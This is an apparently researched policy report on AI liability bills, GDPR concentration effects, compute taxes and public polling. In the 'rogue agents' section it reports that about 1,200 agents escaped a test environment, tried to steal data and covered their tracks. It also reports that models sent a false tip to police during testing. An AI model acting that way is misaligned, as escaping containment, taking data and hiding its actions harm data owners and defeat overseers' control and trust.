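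Supporters of conditional shields hope that developers will be more open about their models' faults if victims can't use the information in court. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would only partly achieve this. Both leave developers liable for recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known danger, so victims could still use an internal report of that danger as evidence. The RISE Act also requires developers to disclose a new kind of failure only after they discover it, so they could avoid that duty by not looking for such failures.

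The case for legal certainty is stronger, since companies struggle to plan around fifty sets of state rules and unpredictable juries. But a government could provide certainty and still make developers pay for harm, as Congress did with vaccines when it taxed doses to compensate injured families.

Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 includes a fund to compensate victims. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue the doctor, whose insurer would probably pay, but under SB 3444 the victims of a chemical attack could sue only the terrorist, who would have nothing close to $1 billion. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without a trial. If developers paid for it through a levy that rose with their compute or the danger of their models, they would bear some of the cost that a shield removes.

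## AI liability and insurance bills, 2022 to 2026

Some legislators tried to shield AI developers from lawsuits while others tried to make them easier to sue. The table lists the main attempts in Europe and the United States. Most aim to compensate victims or make products safer, and none is known to require developers to buy insurance.

| Measure | What would make a developer liable | Latest known stage |
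|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive, 2022 | Carelessness | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | A defective product, even without carelessness | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Breaking the bill's safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Rhode Island bill, 2025 | A model's harmful conduct, even without carelessness | Not passed |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Carelessness or a defective product | In a Senate committee |
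| Senator Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Carelessness | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft, 2026 | Failing to design against catastrophe | In negotiation |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026 | Poor safeguards against hacking | Announced in autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act, 2026 | Harm done by an AI agent, even without carelessness | Discussion draft |

### Europe's two directives

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. Parliament also wanted to cap payments for deaths and injuries at €2 million for each harmful operation of a system, which would have limited the cost to operators. When the European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022, it kept negligence as the basis for liability and left strict liability and insurance to a later review.

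The directive would have changed what a victim had to prove. Suppose an insulin pump's software gives a diabetic far too much insulin. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient must prove that the developer was careless, that this carelessness caused the software to give the wrong dose, and that the dose caused the injury. The link between the carelessness and the wrong dose is often the hardest to prove, because even the developer may not know why a model produced a particular output.

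Under the directive, a court would have presumed that link if it was reasonably likely and the patient had proved the rest of the claim. The developer could have tried to disprove the link. For high-risk systems, a court could also have ordered the developer to hand over evidence, and presumed the developer was careless if it refused. The directive would have covered whatever harms national negligence law already covered, which can include discrimination and lost income.

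Materialtech's *Who's liable for AI harms* describes the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive as a way for consumers to sue over the faults or omissions of AI developers, providers and users. Industry groups argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the EU's other new AI rules, while consumer groups wanted a stronger version. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the directive through Parliament, objected, but the Commission withdrew it that October.

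The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it does more for the patient with the insulin pump. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. The patient must still prove that the pump was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury. A court will presume the defect if the developer withholds evidence, if the pump didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

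The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items at no less than €70 million. The new directive has no such cap. But it keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can remove it. A frontier developer could use this defence if its model behaved dangerously in a way that no existing test could detect.

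Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property or lost data. A bank whose records an AI agent destroyed would have to sue under another law. The directive also covers only products on the market, not models that a developer uses privately for research. It may delay some European products or make them more expensive, but it gives developers little reason to slow the training of new models.

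### SB 1047 in California

California came closer to penalising developers for catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million. It dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

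A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm

Only the state's attorney general could have sued under the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

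The penalty was tied to training cost, so it grew with the size of the model but not with the amount of harm. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. A developer that spends $24 billion a year on R&D compute would fall about three days behind if it paid the larger sum out of that budget, assuming fourfold annual growth. The penalty also excluded the cost of experiments, which take up most R&D compute. The ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model could have caused a much longer delay, because a developer couldn't have paid to avoid it.

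Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly to satisfy Anthropic. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, dropped a proposed agency, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors still opposed it. So did some academics, who feared developers would stop publishing open-weight models if they could be liable for how others used them.

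The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating models by size could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used for risky or trivial decisions.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure. It keeps the size threshold that Newsom had criticised and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law creates no new liability for harm caused by a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer with an R&D compute budget of $24 billion a year spends about that much every 22 minutes.

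### Other states

A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone much further than SB 1047. It would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user by doing something a person could be sued for. The legislature did not pass it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois adopted similar disclosure rules in July 2026, along with a requirement for an annual outside audit.

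*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure can also help a victim prove negligence, since a developer that ignored its own published safety plan would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### The AI LEAD Act

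The most fully drafted proposal in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says the bill should stop companies from putting a quick release ahead of safety but doesn't prevent them from innovating.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let victims sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". Covered harms include injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

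The bill's strict liability is narrower than the rule for blasting, because a victim must still prove that the product was defective. The bill keeps the usual requirement to show a reasonable alternative design but attaches it only to careless design, so a court might have to decide whether it also applies to strict liability claims. A victim doesn't need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define that term.

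Two provisions suit AI particularly well. The bill counts a model's unexpected skills and behaviours as part of its design, so a developer could not easily deny responsibility for them. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of what went wrong inside the model. Ramakrishnan suggests a similar rule for negligence.

Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the victim could collect from the company that deployed the model, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. A hospital that deployed a model would therefore have a reason to avoid developers that might go bankrupt. Foreign developers would have to register an agent in the United States. Where a developer and a deployer are both at fault, the bill calls them jointly and severally liable, but only for the part of the harm each caused, which is weaker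 than the usual rule.

The bill leaves two large gaps in its coverage of catastrophic risk. It provides for damages and other compensation but doesn't mention the punitive damages that Weil's plan depends on. It also requires a strict liability claim to show a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", so strict liability would probably not cover a model that escaped during training or internal testing.

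The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Leake Andersson also doubts that the administration would support it, because a December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI.

### The Senate drafts of 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a much broader draft in March 2026. It would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, let individuals sue, and make developers and deployers share liability, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). It would also repeal Section 230 after two years and settle disputes over copyright and children's safety. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance as written, but that parts of it might appear in narrower bills.

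Blackburn's draft might not produce a single national rulebook, although she presented it as one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that states could still pass more protective laws. A state could therefore add strict liability to the draft's negligence rule.

By September, the Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and let the government block unsafe releases. Stan reports that developers could challenge a block in federal court, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

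The power to block a release would affect timing more directly than a duty of care, because a blocked model earns nothing until the government or a judge allows its release. The developer could still use it internally, unless the final text prohibited that.

### Liability for rogue agents

A series of break-ins by AI agents then made liability more urgent. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report on a Senate hearing held on 30 September. At the hearing, senators heard from AI researchers and legal scholars about how to apply liability to developers (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties supported civil and criminal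 liability, which they expected to give companies more reason to prevent attacks.

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As 葉 explains, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

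This is a negligence rule for one kind of harm, so a developer with reasonable safeguards could carry on as before. But the criminal penalties could matter more than the damages. Murphy said that executives could face jail. Because they would have to serve the sentence themselves, they might delay a release they had doubts about, even if their company could easily pay a fine or damages with its investors' money.

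Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told the same hearing that companies should slow their race to automate AI research, and suggested that the government move compute away from that work. The bill wouldn't do this, and it is narrower than the AI regulation Hawley wants. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

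A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The draft's strict liability focuses on what an agent does, unlike that of the AI LEAD Act.

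Suppose a developer's agents cause $500 million of harm a year, and courts would find the developer careless in a fifth of the cases. The developer would owe $100 million under negligence and $500 million under strict liability. If it took the money from $24 billion of R&D compute spending, the payments would delay it by about one day under negligence and five or six days under strict liability. The draft would slow frontier research substantially only if agents did far more damage, or if the developer kept them off the market and lost the revenue.

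Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

### The administration turns to existing law

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect developers from state penalties when other people misused their models. By the autumn, senior officials were presenting lawsuits as the best way to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of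 hand.

On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force threatened consequences for companies that responded too slowly, but didn't specify any.

Taken literally, Bessent's words describe strict liability, which existing law doesn't clearly impose on AI developers. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended what an agent did on its own. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

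Even when the victim is obvious, the law may not settle whether the developer or its customer should pay. Eastland notes that both influence how a model behaves and that there are few precedents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says it is still unsettled whether developers have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law needs three changes before companies will be held responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

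Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, is more optimistic. He told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can do much of what new legislation would do while Congress is deadlocked. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. If OpenAI lost all twelve, paid $100 million in each, and took the money from the roughly $50 billion it planned to spend on compute that year, it would fall about six days behind.

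Clarkson and Weil may both be right, because Clarkson's cases involve familiar consumer injuries, while Weil is concerned with autonomous agents and catastrophic risks.

The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, one of the main plans to override state AI rules, would preserve product liability and other claims that judges have developed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). It would also preserve state laws about deploying and using AI. Judges could therefore still adopt strict liability for AI, as Weil hopes, but the draft might override a state law that made developers liable for training a dangerous model.

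### Which provisions went first

The European Commission left compulsory insurance and strict liability out of its proposal after industry groups had argued against both. In the United States, neither SB 1047 nor the AI LEAD Act required insurance when introduced, so developers didn't have to fight it.

California's bill next lost the power to penalise a developer before anyone had been harmed, which Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove. Newsom's veto, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had sought, then eliminated the special penalties and damages for catastrophic harm. In New York, the legislature passed fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Hochul negotiated the fines down to $3 million and removed the ban.

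The provisions that companies resisted most were the most likely to delay a model, because they would have let officials act before a disaster or made the developer pay heavily after one. The disclosure requirements survived in all three states partly because the large developers already published much of what the laws require.

The main exception is Europe's Product Liability Directive, which kept strict liability through two years of negotiation. This is probably because it updated a rule that had applied to manufacturers since 1985 and covered injuries that courts already knew how to handle. Trahan's draft would extend strict liability to the conduct of AI agents, but no committee has considered it yet, and Wiener's bill was greatly weakened at that stage.

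## The GDPR and whether costly rules favour the largest firms

The disclosure laws that survived in California, New York and Illinois cost the large developers little. Such a rule can help a large firm if its rivals find it harder to comply. Economists have looked for this effect in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has limited how companies collect and use personal data.

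### How a firm can gain from a cost

The largest firms' simplest advantage comes from fixed costs. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on auditors and lawyers, that would be 0.2 percent of a $24 billion R&D compute budget but half of a $100 million one.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm may welcome a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. It models an industry with one dominant firm and many small rivals. When a rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which raises costs more for small firms that rely on labour than for a large firm that relies on machines.

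If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by:

**Δp = c × e_S(1 − s) / (e_S(1 − s) + e_D)**

Here c is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, s is the dominant firm's market share, e_S is the rivals' elasticity of supply and e_D is the elasticity of demand. Suppose s is one half, e_S is 1 and e_D is 0.5. A rule that costs the rivals $10 a unit raises the price by $5, so a dominant firm whose own costs rise by $2 a unit gains $3 on each unit. But if customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign model, e_D is very large and the price hardly rises, so the dominant firm loses almost $2 on each unit.

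A fixed cost doesn't change what a rival pays to produce one more unit, so it helps the dominant firm only if it causes some rivals to close or keeps potential rivals from starting.

### Website suppliers

The GDPR requires firms to audit their use of personal data, report breaches within 72 hours and delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

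*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. The researchers' software visited each site repeatedly during 2018, posing as a user in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. Concentration, measured as the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, rose by 17 percent.

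The index rose only from 146 to 171, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000, so the market was still very fragmented. But Google and Facebook accounted for the entire increase, and concentration among the other suppliers fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

The websites chose which suppliers to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large supplier may offer a better product or seem less likely to cause legal trouble. A hospital that could be liable for a model's errors might choose a large AI developer for the same reasons.

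By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The main exception was advertising, which still had 6 percent fewer suppliers per site and was 6 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures, partly because the industry was growing anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in the industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they had not been punished.

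*European privacy law and global markets for data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also finds that Google gained market share while most other suppliers lost it. Even websites with no European audience reduced their connections to suppliers.

### Apps and start-ups

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate, based on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted.

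This study has no comparison group, and Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, offer another explanation. Google began removing outdated apps from its store in 2018, after ten years without a removal on that scale. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and there was no similar drop in its store. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable but think the study overestimates how many.

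The original study also surveyed developers directly, which avoids this problem. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These figures support the view that the GDPR reduced the number of apps, though probably by less than the third that disappeared.

Investors also became more cautious. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared start-up funding in the EU and the United States from 2014 to April 2019, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States, and by 30 percent for companies up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months.

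A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent. Deals by European investors fell by 13 percent, but that result was not statistically significant. If some American investors moved their money to start-ups at home, American funding rose as European funding fell, and comparing the two exaggerates Europe's loss.

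### Studies that found smaller effects

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud company to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing. The law had in effect made data 22 percent more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The cost of data rose less for larger firms.

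Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent but their sales did not. *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, an earlier VoxEU account of their work, reports no significant effect on the largest technology companies, while small ones lost twice as much profit as the average firm. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026), in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers*, found that European news websites were as likely to survive as American ones.

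*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that the GDPR hurt smaller firms disproportionately. Yet of the 1,279 fines on public record by September 2022, the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google, while most were for €10,000 or less. A law can therefore fine large firms most heavily and still leave them with a larger share of the market.

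### Which AI measures burden which firms

Whether a measure favours the largest AI developers depends on how the charge varies with size. The table compares four measures, assuming fixed R&D compute budgets, fourfold annual growth and full pass-through of taxes. The progressive tax follows the illustrative schedule given earlier, which starts at $1 billion of R&D compute. The insurance premium buys the same cover for every developer.

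| Measure | Delay with a $24 billion budget | Delay with a $1.5 billion budget | Delay with a $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 100% compute tax | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Progressive compute tax | 4.7 months | 0.6 months | none |
| $50 million compliance duty | half a day | 9 days | 6 months |
| $1.2 billion insurance premium | 2 weeks | 14 months | cannot pay |

Only the progressive tax clearly favours smaller developers. The largest developers can more easily raise money to pay the flat tax, so it is less neutral than it looks. The last two measures do little to slow frontier developers but greatly slow those trying to catch up.

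Most proposals reduce the burden on small firms by exempting them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that rules based on compute could concentrate power, and recommends exempting small-scale computing.

An exemption protects start-ups better than medium-sized challengers. If the main duties in California's SB 53 cost $50 million a year, a firm just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 10 percent of its revenue on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.1 percent. Disclosure probably costs much less than that, but an expensive audit or compulsory insurance could create a similar gap between the leaders and their closest smaller rivals.

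A threshold set in FLOP also covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by a third every year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $20 million in four years. SB 1047 avoided this problem by also requiring that the run cost more than $100 million.

### Open-weight developers and later misuse

Liability for what other people do with a model depends more on how the developer releases it than on how large the developer is. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close a criminal's account and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards.

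Suppose two developers with R&D compute budgets of $1.5 billion release equally capable models. Each year criminals try to use each model for 200 attacks that would each do $5 million of harm, and the developers are strictly liable for the damage. The first developer keeps its model on its own servers and spends $30 million on monitoring, which stops 90 percent of the attacks. It pays $130 million in total, which delays it by about three and a half weeks. The second developer publishes its weights and can't stop any attacks, so it owes $1 billion, which delays it by nine and a half months.

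The publisher may also earn nothing from the people who download its model, so it can't recover the money through higher prices. Under joint and several liability, victims would have a strong reason to sue the publisher for the whole loss, because the attacker may be anonymous or unable to pay. The publisher would remain exposed to lawsuits for as long as anyone kept using the copies, even if it had stopped publishing models years earlier.

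A negligence rule would be easier on open-weight developers if courts accepted precautions taken before release. A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, test the model with its safeguards removed, or give trusted researchers access first. But a court might decide that publishing the weights was careless in itself, which would leave the developer no way to publish and avoid liability.

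The heavier burden may be fair. If nobody can stop people from misusing a published model, publishing it creates more danger, and liability is meant to make the developer pay for that. But published weights also help universities and small companies, which use them for free. Liability charges the developer for the harm without rewarding it for these benefits, so it could discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

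If this liability led a developer to keep its next model private, the firms that learn from published models would be slowed more than the developer. Foreign publishers with no assets in the country could keep publishing, since victims would struggle to collect damages from them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. Critics accuse large AI developers of this when they support regulation, arguing that they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Supporters of the rules reply that the thresholds exempt those rivals.

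Developers' lobbying on SB 1047 mostly fits the simpler explanation that companies resist rules that are expensive for them. The bill's threshold would have spared most small firms, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Lobbying against New York's bill, which also targeted large developers, fits the same explanation.

Anthropic's cautious support for the amended SB 1047 is harder to interpret. A company that already tests its models carefully would pay less to comply than one that doesn't, so it could gain an advantage over other large developers even if every start-up were exempt. But Anthropic might also have supported the bill because it thought the tests were necessary, and its lobbying alone can't show which motive mattered more.

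Disclosure laws cost the leading firms almost nothing, but the laws' thresholds limit how many rivals they can burden. The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 is a better example of a rule that favours the largest firms, because it would not have protected developers whose models were too small to qualify if those models contributed to a catastrophe. OpenAI supported the shield, which would have lowered its own potential costs rather than raised its rivals' costs. Anthropic could also have qualified for the shield but opposed it.

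### Fewer racers or richer leaders

If costly rules did drive smaller developers out, the leaders could pick up their customers, chips and investors. If a leading developer gained $4 billion a year in revenue and added all of it to an existing $24 billion in R&D compute spending, it would reach any given level of compute about six weeks sooner.

Less competition could instead slow the leader by making it feel safer about waiting. If its compute then grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, it would lose about two and a half months against its old schedule every year, and the six-week gain would disappear in about six months. Nobody knows whether growth would slow that much.

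The answer probably depends on which firms leave. A leading developer worries most about rivals that could overtake it within months, and fixed costs are unlikely to drive those rivals out. They would mainly drive out firms far behind the frontier, so the leaders would become richer while the race between them continued. A progressive tax would slow the leaders but keep more rivals close behind them.

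Evidence from the GDPR does little to show which of these possibilities is right. Google gained market share, but the studies of website suppliers don't measure whether it then innovated faster or slower. Johnson's review describes the wider evidence on innovation as mixed. One study found 30 percent more patents among IT service firms, though with a wide margin of error, while a survey of German companies found that the law had made innovation less radical.

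## Public and political support for taxes, liability and bans

Most Americans say they would support new taxes on AI companies. About as many say they would support a pause in AI development, so the polls don't show that a tax would win public support more easily than a ban.

### What voters told pollsters

In October 2026, 64 percent of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, according to Ramzanali. The poll was for a group called Project 270, and one of the polling firms, Impact Research, works for Democrats. Some of these voters may mainly want to tax big technology companies such as Amazon or Meta rather than AI.

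A June 2026 poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, found that 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to help pay for support for workers. The tax would apply to any large employer that automates, not just AI developers. According to The New Republic, which published the group's polling, the sample was 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. More voters, at least 80 percent, wanted the government to support retraining, which the tax would help pay for. Sixty percent wanted a pause on building data centres while officials studied their effects.

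Support for pausing AI development is about as high. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an "immediate pause on development until safety is proven". Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have favoured both. The institute has a stake in the result because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

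Neutral pollsters have mostly asked about speed and regulation. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that view among 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) both found majorities in favor of more or stricter regulation.

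| Position | Share agreeing | Who answered | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% | Battleground-state voters, October 2026 | Project 270 |
| Tax large corporations that replace workers with AI | 69% | Working-class voters, June 2026 | Working Families Power |
| Pause data centre construction to study its effects | 60% | Working-class voters, 2026 | Working Families Power |
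| Pause advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Adults, 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | AP-NORC |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | Adults, 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 59% | Adults, August 2026 | Rutgers |

The small differences between these figures mean little, because the questions and samples differ. None of the results concerns strict liability or compulsory insurance.

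The tax results also don't show how much voters would be willing to pay. If a company passed H.R. 10044's 3 percent tax on to customers, a $20 chatbot subscription would cost 60 cents more a month. A tax high enough to set users back by a year would be about 1,200 percent and raise the price to $260. Support would probably fall well before the tax got that high. *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau 2026), a survey for the progressive polling project Navigator, found that of the messages about technology companies, those about harm to children and products that cost people money worried people most.

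### Who wants to tax AI

The main supporters of AI taxes are progressive Democrats and public-sector unions, who want to spend the money on workers. They include the sponsors of the bills in Congress and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue to go directly to the public, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Anton Korinek, who doesn't support a compute tax himself, said in May that the idea had become "much more mainstream" within three months.

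Republicans are more divided on taxing AI companies than their party's record on taxes might suggest. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley calls the effort "not bad", while Senator Mike Rounds objects that a tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere. A tax designed to slow AI would strengthen his objection, because the slowdown he warns about would be its goal.

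Some executives have accepted a tax too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a May 2025 interview with Axios that the government take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time someone uses a model. He called this a "token tax" and acknowledged that it was against his economic interest. Three percent is also H.R. 10044's starting rate on revenue. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo would accept a higher rate, but his company doesn't train frontier models.

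In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax to support people who lose their jobs permanently. To prevent catastrophes, he would instead let the government block a model's release if outside tests showed unacceptable risks.

### Who prefers lawsuits or direct limits

Liability has more support among conservatives than taxes do, partly because courts can enforce it without a new agency. Eastland reports that Scott Bessent and David Sacks would rely on existing law. Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn want new grounds for suing AI companies, and several Democrats want strict liability for what AI agents do. These politicians agree that companies should pay for harm, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to pay even if it was careful.

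Trial lawyers, some of whom are already suing AI companies, would gain work from almost any expansion of liability and lose work under a liability shield such as SB 3444.

Safety groups tend to ask for liability or direct limits rather than taxes. The Future of Life Institute supports joint liability for catastrophes and a ban on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project prefers rules on how developers divide their compute.

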